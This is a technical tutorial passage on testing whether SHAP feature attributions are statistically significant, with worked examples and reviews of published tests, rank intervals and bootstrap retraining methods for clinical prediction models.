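# Testing whether SHAP attributions are statistically significant

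## What a SHAP value measures and what "significant" can mean

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of a statistical or machine-learning model. It divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the input features. If the model predicts a patient's blood pressure, for example, SHAP might assign a few units of that difference to age, a few to body mass index, and a fraction of a unit to sex. Each feature's share is its SHAP value. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They took the rule for dividing the difference from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how players who win a prize together should share it.

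Medical researchers often use SHAP to rank predictors, but the ranking doesn't show where the real predictors stop. Nearly every feature gets a nonzero SHAP value, whether or not it has anything to do with the outcome. *Machine learning for prediction of newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation*, a study of heart-attack patients, ranks predictors by SHAP and sets P < 0.05 as its threshold for statistical significance. But the tests it lists for that threshold (Student's t, Mann-Whitney, chi-square) compare patient characteristics, not SHAP values. *Practical guide to SHAP analysis* (Ponce‐Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial for drug developers, advises choosing a cut-off case by case from domain knowledge, because no general rule exists.

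A statistical test could supply a rule. Several tests for SHAP now exist, and the main difference between them is the hypothesis under test.

### The Shapley formula

Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues explain Shapley's rule with three drugs, A, B and C, that together produce a response in 90% of patients. Alone, they produce a response in 40%, 50% and 60% of patients, respectively. A with B reaches 70%, A with C 65%, and B with C 80%. The rule is used to work out how much of the 90% to attribute to drug A.

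The Shapley value of drug A is the average number of points A adds across every possible order of adding the three drugs. In a third of the orders, A comes first and adds 40 points. In a sixth, it comes second after B and adds 20, and in another sixth, it comes second after C and adds 5. In the remaining third, it comes last and adds 10. The average is 20.8 points. The same calculation gives 33.3 for B and 35.8 for C, and the three values add up to 90.

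In general, let there be $d$ players, and let $v(S)$ be the value that a subset $S$ of them achieves. The Shapley value of player $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what $j$ adds to the subset $S$, and the fraction in front is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$.

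Shapley proved that this is the only rule with these four properties. The shares add up to the total, players who contribute identically get equal shares, the shares for two games combined are the sums of the shares for each, and a player $j$ who adds nothing to any subset gets $\phi_j=0$. The last of these, the null-player property, matters most for testing. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that its converse is false. A player can add something to one subset, take the same amount away from another, and still get $\phi_j=0$.

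### From game to model

To apply the formula to a model, someone has to decide what the model predicts when it "has" only some of the features. Most models cannot run with blanks. The usual answer is the marginal value function: keep the patient's own values for the features in $S$, fill in the others from a set of other records, and average the predictions,

$$v_x(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{-S})\bigr].$$

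The records that supply the missing values are the background data. Lundberg and Lee originally defined $v_x(S)$ by filling in the absent features given the known ones, which is conditional SHAP, and used the marginal version as an approximation that assumes independent features. The most common open-source packages now use the marginal version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026).

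Two analysts with the same trained model can get different SHAP values if only one of them supplies background data. The documentation of the SHAP package for Python recommends 100 to 1000 random background records for tree models. If the user supplies none, the package currently uses, by default, the number of training records that went down each branch of each tree.

A case with two features is small enough to do by hand. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of a complication from two yes/no features, smoking and diabetes. Its predictions are 10% for patients with neither, 14% for smoking only, 12% for diabetes only and 22% for both. The background data hold one patient of each type. For a patient who smokes and has diabetes:

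- With no features known, the average prediction is (10 + 14 + 12 + 22)/4 = 14.5.
- With only smoking known, it is (14 + 22)/2 = 18.
- With only diabetes known, it is (12 + 22)/2 = 17.
- With both known, it is 22.

Smoking adds 3.5 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 4.25. Diabetes adds 2.5 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 3.25. The two values add up to 7.5 points, the difference between 22 and 14.5.

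If two of the predictions change, to 13% for diabetes only and 13% for both, then for the same patient diabetes adds half a point if it comes first and removes half a point if it comes second. Its SHAP value is exactly zero, even though the model uses diabetes, which raises the prediction by 3 points in non-smokers and lowers it by 1 point in smokers. Raskutti and colleagues warn about this cancellation.

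Researchers usually condense the SHAP values of many patients into one score per feature, the mean absolute SHAP. For $m$ patients it is

$$\hat I_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl|\phi_j(x_i)\bigr|.$$

Taking absolute values before averaging stops positive and negative SHAP values in different patients from canceling out. In the altered diabetes model, the four types of patient have SHAP values of 0, 0, 1 and −1 for diabetes, and the mean absolute SHAP is 0.5. When features are independent, the mean absolute SHAP across a whole population is zero only if the model ignores the feature.

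A SHAP score has the same units as the prediction it explains. In the blood-pressure model of Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues, age had a mean absolute SHAP value of 5.86 mm Hg. In their breast-cancer classifier, the leading feature scored 0.26 when they explained probabilities and 3.81 when they explained log-odds, so a score means little without its scale.

### A useless feature with a non-zero score

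The following example will come back throughout. There are 100 patients and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The outcome is

$$Y=X_1+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with variance 1. $X_2$ is useless. The analyst does not know this, and fits an ordinary least-squares regression with both features, getting the coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$.

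SHAP values for a linear model are simple. Whatever subset of features comes before $j$, learning $x_j$ changes the average prediction by the same amount, so the weights in Shapley's formula drop out and

$$\phi_j(x)=b_j\,(x_j-\bar x_j),$$

with $\bar x_j$ the mean of the feature in the background data. Lundberg and Lee give this result for independent features, and Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues checked it on 2000 simulated observations with the general-purpose Kernel SHAP algorithm.

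The useless feature's SHAP values therefore depend on $b_2$, and $b_2$ is almost never zero. Its standard error, the typical distance by which an estimate misses its target, is about $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$. The mean absolute SHAP of $X_2$ is the size of $b_2$ times the average distance of $x_2$ from its mean. A standard normal variable lies $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ from its mean on average. The average size of $b_2$ is accordingly $0.1\times0.80=0.08$, and the average score of the useless feature is

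$$0.1\times\frac{2}{\pi}\approx 0.064.$$

The score for $X_2$ varies around that figure from study to study, and in one study in twenty it exceeds 0.156. It is never exactly zero, because the estimate is continuous. $X_1$ scores about 0.80, so the ranking is enough to tell the two apart here, but it would not be if $X_1$ were a weak predictor.

A fixed cut-off does not help either, because the noise depends on the number of patients. With a cut-off of 0.05 and 100 patients, the useless feature passes in about half of all studies. With the same cut-off and 10,000 patients, a feature with a true coefficient of 0.03 scores about 0.024 and fails, although its estimate is three standard errors from zero and the effect is very probably real.

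Some models produce SHAP values of exactly zero. A lasso penalty can set a regression coefficient to zero, and a tree may never split on a given feature. But large flexible models usually use every column to some extent, so even uninformative features can get nonzero scores. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists correcting the scores of uninformative features among its method's applications.

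### Four sources of variation

If the analyst repeated the whole study, the scores would change, and for four separate reasons.

Monte Carlo error comes from the sampling used to compute SHAP values. An exact Shapley value needs $2^{d-1}$ subsets per feature, which is infeasible for most models with many features, so software samples subsets and usually background records too. In the running example, sampling subsets adds no error, but sampling the background does. The mean of 100 background records differs from the true mean by about 0.1, which shifts every patient's SHAP value for $X_1$ by about 0.1 in the same direction and can change its sign for a patient close to average.

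Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the effect of the background sample by explaining the same predictions five times, each time with a different sample of 100 background records. For a neural network on a diabetes dataset of 392 patients, the feature that ranked first on average across the five runs also ranked first in about 96–97% of the individual results. On a credit dataset of 45,000 people, the figure was only 70%. The datasets have eight and ten features, so the software could evaluate every subset of features, and the disagreement comes from the background records alone.

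Another source of variation is the choice of patients to explain. Once the model is trained, the SHAP values of new, independent patients are independent draws from one distribution, and *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses this fact to build tests. The average of these values has ordinary sampling error. In the running example, the average distance of $x_2$ from its mean has a standard error of 0.06 over 100 patients and 0.13 over 20, against a true value of 0.80. This error scales the score up or down, but it cannot make a useless feature look useful.

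The choice of training patients matters more, because it determines $b_2$ and therefore every result in the example so far. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) separate the uncertainty about a fixed model's explanation from the larger uncertainty that comes from refitting the model on new data. Only the larger one is relevant to claims about the population, and an analysis that fixes the model understates it. They also split the error of an explanation into variance and bias. The estimates in this example have both. The true score of $X_2$ is zero and the average estimate is 0.064, so the estimates are biased upward.

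Tree models produce a similar result through a different mechanism. Each leaf, or end point, of a tree predicts the proportion of its own training patients who had the outcome. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a leaf with 60 patients, 20 of whom had the outcome. Adding one patient whose outcome is unknown would leave the prediction between 0.33 and 0.34, almost unchanged. In a leaf of 6 patients, 2 of whom had the outcome, the same addition could put the prediction anywhere from 0.29 to 0.43. SHAP values are weighted sums of leaf predictions, so they change too, and new data can also alter the tree's splits.

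The last source of variation is the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in model fitting. Least squares has no seed, so this source doesn't affect the running example, but boosted trees with subsampling and neural networks depend on it. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 23% of feature pairs had no stable order of importance across 50 models trained on the same records with different seeds. The proportion rose to 37% when each run also used its own split into training and test records. The paper attributes the increase to the changing test set, but a new split also changes the training records, which may explain some of it.

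Hwang and colleagues found that the seed generally caused more disagreement than background sampling on their two small datasets (392 and 988 records), while background sampling caused more on the two with about 45,000 records. Most clinical datasets are closer in size to the two small ones.

More computation reduces Monte Carlo error, and averaging over many fits reduces the effect of the seed, but neither reduces the sampling error from the training patients. An analyst can rerun SHAP a thousand times on one fitted regression and get a very precise but wrong score for the useless feature.

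### Four null hypotheses

A statistical test checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with a null hypothesis, a statement that some effect is absent. The tests that researchers apply to SHAP involve at least four different null hypotheses, and Raskutti and colleagues argue that methods should not be substituted for one another unless they target the same one. In the table, $\hat f$ is the trained model, $X_{-j}$ stands for all features except $X_j$, and $\phi_j(X;\mu_0)$ is the SHAP value computed from $\mu_0$, the true average outcome for patients with given features.

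| Null hypothesis | In symbols | In words | A clinical question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-use null | $\hat f(x)=g(x_{-j})$ for all $x$ | This trained model does not use the feature | Does the risk calculator our hospital bought react to a patient's sex? |
| Population null | $\mathbb{E}\,\lvert\phi_j(X;\mu_0)\rvert=0$ | The feature's Shapley importance is zero in the population the patients came from | Does average blood pressure in patients like ours vary with this marker? |
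| Conditional independence null | $Y\perp X_j\mid X_{-j}$ | Once the other features are known, this one says nothing more about the outcome | Is a new blood test worth ordering if we already have age, weight and cholesterol? |
| Complete null | $Y\perp(X_1,\dots,X_d)$ | No feature has any relation to the outcome | Is there any signal in this panel of 40 proteins? |

For the useless feature $X_2$, the model-use null is false because the regression gives $X_2$ a non-zero coefficient, so the regression's predictions change with $x_2$. The population null and the conditional independence null are both true, because $X_2$ plays no part in the outcome. The complete null is false because of $X_1$.

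A flawless test of the model-use null would therefore correctly reject it for $X_2$ in every study. A reader would be wrong, however, to take "the model uses this marker" to mean "this marker predicts the disease". Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues make the same distinction, though not in terms of testing. They explain that SHAP shows how features contribute to a model's predictions, not how they contribute to actual outcomes.

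Even tests on a single trained model can have different null hypotheses. *AICO* (2025) tests the null hypothesis that hiding the feature does not systematically worsen the model's predictions on test patients. This is close to the model-use null but concerns accuracy. It is true for $X_2$, whose coefficient is pure noise, because hiding $X_2$ slightly improves predictions for new patients.

The population null and the conditional independence null agree on $X_2$, but they do not always agree. Suppose a marker has no effect on average blood pressure but makes it more variable. The population null is then true because $\mu_0$ does not depend on the marker, but the conditional independence null is false because the distribution of blood pressure does. This cannot happen with a yes/no outcome, because the average determines the whole distribution. Correlation between features can also make the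 nulls disagree, but only for some versions of the Shapley value. Under the marginal value function, a feature that adds nothing once the others are known drops out of $\mu_0$ and has a SHAP value of zero, however strongly it correlates with them, unless it is an exact copy. Conditional SHAP can still give such a feature credit for information it shares with the others, and so can Shapley values that measure how well each subset of features predicts the outcome. *MinShap* (2026) uses this last kind of value and removes the shared credit by replacing Shapley's average over feature orders with the smallest contribution in any order.

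If the complete null holds, the population null and the conditional independence null both hold for every feature. The complete null does not imply the model-use null, because a regression fitted to pure noise still gives its features non-zero coefficients. Rejecting the complete null shows that some feature matters, but not which one.

### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose the analyst gets $b_2=0.15$ and a mean absolute SHAP of about 0.12. If the population null is true, $b_2$ behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and about 13% of such draws lie at least 0.15 from zero. This 0.13 is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

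By convention, a result is significant when the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, usually 0.05. Here that requires $b_2$ to be more than 0.196 from zero, which corresponds to a score above 0.156. The type I error rate is how often a test declares a feature significant when the null hypothesis is true. A valid test at the 0.05 level has a type I error rate of at most 5% for the null hypothesis it was built for, but the rate can be anything for a different null. For example, a test that always rejects the model-use null for $X_2$ has a 100% error rate if its result is read as a claim about the population.

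Power is how often a test detects a feature whose null hypothesis is false. It depends on the size of the effect and the number of patients. For a feature with a true coefficient of 0.2, the test above has a power of about 29% with 50 patients, 52% with 100, and 98% with 400. In a small study, a non-significant result is weak evidence that a feature is useless.

A confidence interval gives a range instead of a yes-or-no answer. For $b_2=0.15$, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.35. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if many research groups repeated the study, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Researchers can check this in simulations, where they know the true value. Golchian and Wright did so for mean absolute SHAP, with 1000 repetitions per setting. They found that intervals from a standard variance formula generally contained the true value too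 rarely, because the formula ignores the overlap between resampled training sets.

A 95% interval that excludes zero is equivalent to a p-value below 0.05 for a coefficient, but not for mean absolute SHAP. That score cannot be negative, so an interval built from the range of its positive values will exclude zero whether or not the feature is useful.

Finally, testing more features raises the chance of a false finding. If a study runs independent tests on 20 useless features at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false finding is $1-0.95^{20}=64\%$. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature here needs a p-value of at most 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5% but reduces power. With 100 patients and a true coefficient of 0.3, power falls from about 85% to 49%.

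A less strict alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false findings among the features declared significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times $q/m$, where $q$ is the tolerated rate. It then declares the feature with that p-value and all those before it significant. At $q=0.10$, a laboratory that follows up ten of the significant genes should be prepared for about one of them to be a false finding.

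## Tests on the SHAP values of a single trained model

For a trained model, SHAP gives each patient one value per feature, so 100 patients yield 100 values for each feature. The easiest way to get a p-value is to treat these values as a sample and run an ordinary statistical test on them. The model stays fixed, which limits what the p-value can mean.

### A t-test on the patients' SHAP values

A one-sample t-test checks whether the average of $n$ numbers differs from zero. Its statistic $t$ is the average divided by $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the numbers. With 100 patients, a $t$ above about 2 is significant at the 0.05 level.

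In the running example, the absolute SHAP values of the useless feature $X_2$ are $|b_2|$ times each patient's distance from the mean of $x_2$. Those distances have an average of about 0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.60, because $x_2$ is normal with variance 1. Therefore

$$t\approx\frac{0.80\,|b_2|}{0.60\,|b_2|/\sqrt n}\approx 1.32\sqrt n .$$

The coefficient cancels out of $t$, so with 100 patients $t$ is about 13 and the p-value is about $10^{-23}$, whether $b_2$ is 0.15 or 0.0001. The real predictor $X_1$ also gets a $t$ of about 13. With only 20 patients, $t$ is still 5.9. The ordinary test of the coefficient, by contrast, gave a p-value of 0.13 for $b_2=0.15$.

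The mean of absolute values is zero only if every value is zero, so this test rejects for practically any feature that the model uses. It also does not account for the error that matters, which is the error in $b_2$. All 100 SHAP values share the same $b_2$, so if it is 0.15 too high, it is too high for every patient, and comparing patients with one another cannot reveal the error.

Keeping the signs does not help. If the background data are the same 100 patients, the signed SHAP values of $X_2$ are $b_2(x_2-\bar x_2)$, which average exactly zero. The same is true of $X_1$, so $t$ is zero for both features, as it is for every feature in any model that adds up separate effects of its features. If the background is a different sample of 100 patients, the average is $b_2$ times the difference between the two samples' means of $x_2$. The coefficient again cancels out of $t$, and the test only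 measures whether the explained patients happen to have higher values of the feature than the background patients. $X_1$ and $X_2$ would each pass in about 16% of studies.

### The CLE-SH package

In *CLE-SH*, Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) describe a Python package that automates tests on patients' SHAP values. They wrote it after reviewing recent medical papers, most of which showed an arbitrary number of top features. The user supplies the feature table, the SHAP values and a name for the outcome, and the package then works in four steps.

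1. **Number of features.** CLE-SH ranks the features by mean absolute SHAP and compares each feature's absolute SHAP values with those of the next feature down. If both sets look normal on a Shapiro–Wilk test, it uses a paired t-test, and otherwise a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares ranks instead of averages. A p-value below 0.05 marks a cut in the ranking. By default, CLE-SH keeps between 10 and 20 features and chooses the number with the largest difference from the next cut.
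2. **Type of feature.** A feature with two distinct values is binary. One with more than ten is continuous, and anything in between is discrete.
3. **Tests of each feature.** The test depends on the type, as the table below shows.
4. **Interactions.** For each important feature, CLE-SH uses a function of the SHAP library to find one partner feature. It then tests whether the SHAP values of the important feature depend on the partner.

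| Type of feature | Within each category | Between categories or across values |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | One-sample t-test or Wilcoxon signed-rank test of the SHAP values against zero | Two-sample t-test or Mann–Whitney test |
| Discrete | The same | Analysis of variance or Kruskal–Wallis test, then Tukey's test to find which categories differ |
| Continuous | None | Fits a straight line, a quadratic and an S-shaped curve to the SHAP values, and keeps the best-fitting curve that is significant |

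The package never receives the outcomes, so it cannot check whether a feature predicts them. In the running example, the SHAP values of $X_2$ are an exact linear function of $x_2$, so a straight line fits them perfectly and its p-value is zero. A useless binary feature also appears significant. In a linear regression, all patients in the same category have the same SHAP value, so the values for the two categories differ with no overlap.

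Kim and colleagues tried the package on five medical datasets with 198 to 2009 records. They trained five XGBoost models (boosted decision trees) per dataset, each on four fifths of the records, and pooled the SHAP values of the remaining fifths. All 51 continuous features that CLE-SH kept across the five datasets had a significant curve. We would expect this if the tests almost always give a significant result, but it doesn't prove that they do, because some of these features surely predict the outcome.

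The first step is also less selective than it looks. In the datasets with 12 and 17 features, CLE-SH kept every feature. By default it keeps at least ten features, so it would keep at least ten of 40 proteins even if all 40 were pure noise.

Kim and colleagues intend CLE-SH for early exploration rather than final confirmation, and warn that very large datasets can make negligible effects significant. The t-test above has a worse problem, because adding patients also makes its result more significant for a feature whose true effect is exactly zero.

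*$\phi$-Table* (2025) instead selects features by SHAP, regresses the fitted model's predictions on them, and reports a standard error and p-value for each coefficient. In the running example the predictions are an exact linear function of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so this regression has no residual error and $X_2$ is again significant. As *$\phi$-Table* says, these are coefficients of the model's response, so they should not be read as coefficients of the disease.

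### Certifying the top features against Monte Carlo error

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) takes the trained model as given and tests whether the top of a SHAP ranking would stay the same with unlimited computation.

Their method starts from an estimate with a known error. For example, Shapley Sampling draws random orders of the features, records how much feature $j$ adds in each order, and averages these contributions. With enough orders, the average $\hat\phi_j$ is approximately normal around the exact SHAP value, and the spread of the individual contributions gives its standard error $\sigma_j$.

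The feature that comes first in a noisy ranking may owe its place to luck. If two features are equally important, an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, applied to whichever came out ahead, is wrong 10% of the time. Goldwasser and Hooker correct for this by computing the p-value conditional on the leading feature having won. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, as it is when the standard errors are equal, the result is simple:

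$$p=2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\phi_{1}-\hat\phi_{2}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{1}^2+\sigma_{2}^2}}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

Take the patient who smokes and has diabetes, with SHAP values of 4.25 and 3.25. Smoking adds 3.5 or 5 points depending on the order, so a single random order has a standard deviation of 0.75, and so does one for diabetes. With 25 orders per feature, each standard error is 0.15. A gap of 1 point is then 4.7 standard errors of the difference, and smoking is safely first. If the estimated gap were 0.1, the p-value would be 0.64. The sample-size formula in the paper,

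$$n'=\left(\frac{1.96}{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}\right)^2(s_1^2+s_2^2),$$

with $s_j$ the standard deviation of a single order, puts the requirement at about 430 orders per feature. Halving the gap quadruples the cost.

Two procedures build on this test. The first certifies the order of the top features. It tests the top feature against all the others, then the second feature against all those below it, and so on until a test fails. If $K$ tests succeed, the order of the top $K$ features is correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate. The second procedure certifies which features are in the top $K$, but not their order. The user fixes $K$ in advance, and each of the top $K$ features must test higher than every feature outside the set. The guarantee assumes that the estimates are unbiased, normal and independent, with known variances. Kernel SHAP violates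 the independence assumption because it estimates all features from the same samples, but the error rates in the experiments still stayed within $\alpha$.

Sampling until the test passes raises the error rate, because every extra check is another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that avoid this problem. SPRT-SHAP replaces the p-value with a sequential test that stays valid however often the analyst checks the result. When StableSHAP cannot separate two features, it discards their samples, estimates how many new ones it needs, and retests them on fresh samples.

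They tested the methods on neural networks for five public datasets, two of them breast-cancer datasets with about 570 records each. They ran SHAP 50 times on each of 30 cases per dataset and counted how often a certified ranking was wrong, taking the most common ranking as the truth. At a tolerated error rate of 5%, the highest error rate for any case was 4%. StableSHAP came closer to its limit, with error rates of up to 10% when 10% was tolerated. SPRT-SHAP was more conservative and almost never certified the order of the top five features within its limit of 50,000 samples.

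The test's validity is convincing, but the rankings were often too unstable for it to confirm. On German Credit, a dataset of 1000 loan applicants, the test at the 5% level could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases.

A certified ranking applies only to the model being explained. Suppose the running example has another useless feature, $X_3$, and the regression gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.15 and $X_3$ a coefficient of 0.05. Their mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.12 and 0.04. Given the background data, SHAP values for a linear regression can be computed exactly, so there is no Monte Carlo error and $X_2$ ranks above $X_3$ with certainty. With enough computation, a test can distinguish any two features with unequal scores, even if neither is related to the outcome.

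### Confidence intervals for ranks

Even with exact SHAP values, a feature's rank can depend on which patients the analyst chooses to explain. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, define a feature's true rank as the rank it would have if the analyst explained infinitely many patients with the same model. They build an interval for each feature's rank so that, with a chosen probability, all the intervals simultaneously contain the true ranks.

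For every pair of features, the method subtracts one feature's absolute SHAP value from the other's in each patient and runs a one-sided paired t-test on the differences in each direction, so seven features require 42 tests. Holm's procedure, which is less conservative than the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by 42, the next by 41, and so on, and raises any adjusted p-value that is lower than the one before it to match. A feature's lowest possible rank is one plus the number of significantly less important features, and its highest possible rank is the total number of features minus the number of significantly more important ones.

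Neuhof and Benjamini illustrate this with a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. They explained the model's predictions for 50 records and set the confidence level at 90%. A rank of 7 marks the most important feature.

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Observed rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 7 | 7 |
| Year | 44.8 | 6 | 6 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 5 | 4–5 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 4 | 3–5 |
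| Month | 24.0 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Day | 5.7 | 1 | 1 |

Working day ranks significantly above weather and day and significantly below hour and year, but it is not significantly different from temperature or month. Across 1000 different samples of 50 records, one order of the seven features appeared in 69% of the samples, and the same order with working day and month swapped appeared in 29%.

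A simpler method would be to draw bootstrap samples of the patients, rank the features in each, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each feature's ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini found that such intervals often miss the true ranks. This can happen when features are tied. Suppose ten features have the same true score, so that each could rightly hold any rank from 1 to 10, and one of them ranks first in the original sample by chance. Every bootstrap sample is drawn from those same patients, so this feature tends to rank high in them too. It almost never comes last, and its interval wrongly excludes rank 10. Each interval also has its own chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of features.

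In simulations with 10 to 50 features, the intervals from pairwise tests nearly always contained all the true ranks, although they were designed to do so only 90% of the time, so they are wider than necessary. Goldwasser and Hooker's procedure tended to confirm more top ranks on the German Credit data because it does not correct for every pair.

The pairwise method failed badly in one simulation by Neuhof and Benjamini, with 30 correlated features whose SHAP values had very long tails, meaning that a few cases had extreme values. The Holm version covered all the true ranks in 8% of trials with 100 explained cases and in 1% with 500 or more. A bootstrap-based correction did so in 63% of trials with 100 cases but only 14% with 3000. The averages of such features depend on rare cases that most samples lack, so the t-test understates the uncertainty. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a robust test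 in this situation, and medical data with a few extreme laboratory values may well need one.

For the two useless features above, with 100 patients, the paired t-test gives a $t$ of about 8.4. The intervals would place $X_2$ clearly above $X_3$. That order is correct for this regression, but both coefficients are noise, and another set of training patients could reverse it. Neuhof and Benjamini also apply their method to retrained models, using each model's importance scores as one observation. With ten random forests, each trained on 3000 records, the ranks were visibly uncertain. This version tests the ranking across trained models rather than within one.

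Zhu and colleagues address part of the same problem within a single tree model. Their method computes a range for each SHAP value as the leaf predictions vary, and ranks one feature above another if the first feature's lowest value exceeds the second's highest. The analyst sets how much the predictions may vary by choosing a number of imaginary extra patients, and a larger number makes a ranking harder to certify. The method reflects some of the uncertainty from small leaves, but Zhu and colleagues leave a detailed study of rankings to future work.

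### How much disagreement is a lot?

Hwang and colleagues explained the same predictions five times with different background samples and measured how much the SHAP values differed between runs. For each patient, they compared all ten pairs of runs by the distance between the SHAP values and by the overlap of the three top features. They did not test a null hypothesis about features.

Each measure has its own random reference. For the distance, they randomly split a total of 0.4 among the features twice and calculated the typical distance between the two splits. For rankings, they used the Mallows model, which generates shuffled versions of one shared order. The probability of a version is proportional to $q^{k}$, where $k$ is the number of feature pairs ordered differently than in the shared order and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. They tried $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5 and took the smallest average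 disagreement as the threshold.

With 100 randomly chosen background records, the distance between SHAP values exceeded its threshold in about 0% of comparisons. But for a neural network designed for tabular data, the difference between the top-three feature lists exceeded its threshold in 30% of comparisons on the diabetes dataset and 49% on the large credit dataset. Small changes in SHAP values can reorder features with similar scores.

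Hwang and colleagues say that their thresholds are descriptive and have no set false-positive rate, so these percentages are not rejection rates. They also chose $q$ to match the disagreement they had observed, so the thresholds are not independent of the disagreement they are used to judge. For the top-three lists, the choice of $q$ has little effect because the threshold is lower than the smallest possible non-zero disagreement, so any difference between the two lists exceeds it.

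Their closest equivalent to a p-value is a score for a single case, the probability that five shuffled rankings from the Mallows model disagree at least as much as the five actual runs. For one loan applicant with a 94% predicted risk of default, the score was 0.002, and no feature ranked in the top three in four of the five runs. The median applicant in the same dataset scored 0.68 and had three features that did. A low score is a reason to distrust the explanation of that case, but it doesn't show whether any feature is related to default.

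The diabetes dataset is small enough to use all 313 training patients as background. When Hwang and colleagues did this instead of using a sample of 100, the disagreement between runs fell to about zero. On German Credit, whose 16 features forced the software to sample feature subsets, 9–13% of comparisons for the neural networks still disagreed when the full background was used.

Replacing the background with 100 cluster centers is a poor shortcut. It made the runs agree with one another, but on the large credit dataset the top-three lists exceeded the threshold in 78–90% of comparisons with the full-background result. For a decision tree, the rate was 89% with cluster centers and 6% with a plain random sample of 100 records.

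### When the trained model is the right subject

All these methods concern either the model-use null or the ranking of features within one model. Sometimes that is what a user needs to know. For example, a hospital that has bought a risk calculator may want to know whether the calculator's predictions depend on a patient's sex. The hospital can check this without a p-value by changing the recorded sex of some patients and running the calculator again. A single changed prediction shows that the calculator uses sex. If no prediction changes, the result applies only to the patients tested.

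A doctor who gives a patient the main reasons for a prediction needs those reasons to be the same when the software runs again. Goldwasser and Hooker's procedures suit this case. When the model has few features, evaluating every feature subset with the full background dataset also works.

Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals suit a hospital that wants to know which inputs drive a model's predictions across its own patients, perhaps to decide which measurements staff must record most carefully. The patients whose predictions are explained should be a sample of those the hospital will treat, preferably not the ones in the training data. In a study of 100 patients, holding back 20 for explanation leaves only 80 for training and gives wide intervals.

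Reporting a new biomarker is a claim about the disease, so the p-value has to account for how much a coefficient such as $b_2$ would change with a different training set.

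## Bootstrap resampling with retraining

We could directly measure how much $b_2$ depends on the training patients by recruiting another 100 patients, refitting the regression, and repeating this many times. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron proposed in 1979, instead reuses the patients already in the study. Each bootstrap sample consists of 100 random draws with replacement from the original 100 patients, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. Refitting the model on many such samples shows how much the SHAP scores change with the training patients.

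### The procedure

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of $n$ patients from the $n$ in the study.
2. Repeat every step that used the data, including filling in missing values, choosing features, tuning the model's settings and training it.
3. Compute SHAP values for a set of patients, and from them each feature's mean absolute SHAP.
4. Store the scores and go back to step 1, until there are $B$ sets of scores.
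5. For each feature, sort the $B$ scores. The scores at the 2.5% and 97.5% points form a 95% percentile interval. The proportion of runs in which the feature ranked in the top $K$, or in which the model used it at all, is its selection frequency.

Step 1 draws patients rather than rows of the data file. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as 30 independent units. For this reason, *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), an audit of Parkinson's disease models, resampled by person.

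Step 2 takes a lot of computation, so analysts may be tempted to shorten it. For example, a team might screen 7000 genes on the full dataset and then bootstrap only a model of the best 50. Every run then starts from genes that did well in this group of patients, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the screening.

In step 3, you can explain either a fixed set of patients or the out-of-bag patients, meaning those the bootstrap sample missed (about 37% of the total). A fixed set, with fixed background data, keeps everything but the training the same from run to run, but requires holding those patients out of training. Using the out-of-bag patients requires no held-out set, but each run explains different patients, which adds some variation beyond that from training.

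*Bootstrapping-based regularisation for reducing individual prediction instability in clinical risk prediction models* (Matijevic and Yau, 2026) follows a published minimum of 100 bootstrap models. That is few for a 95% interval, because only two or three of the 100 scores lie beyond each endpoint. A thousand runs would give more stable endpoints.

### Resampling the explained patients or the training patients

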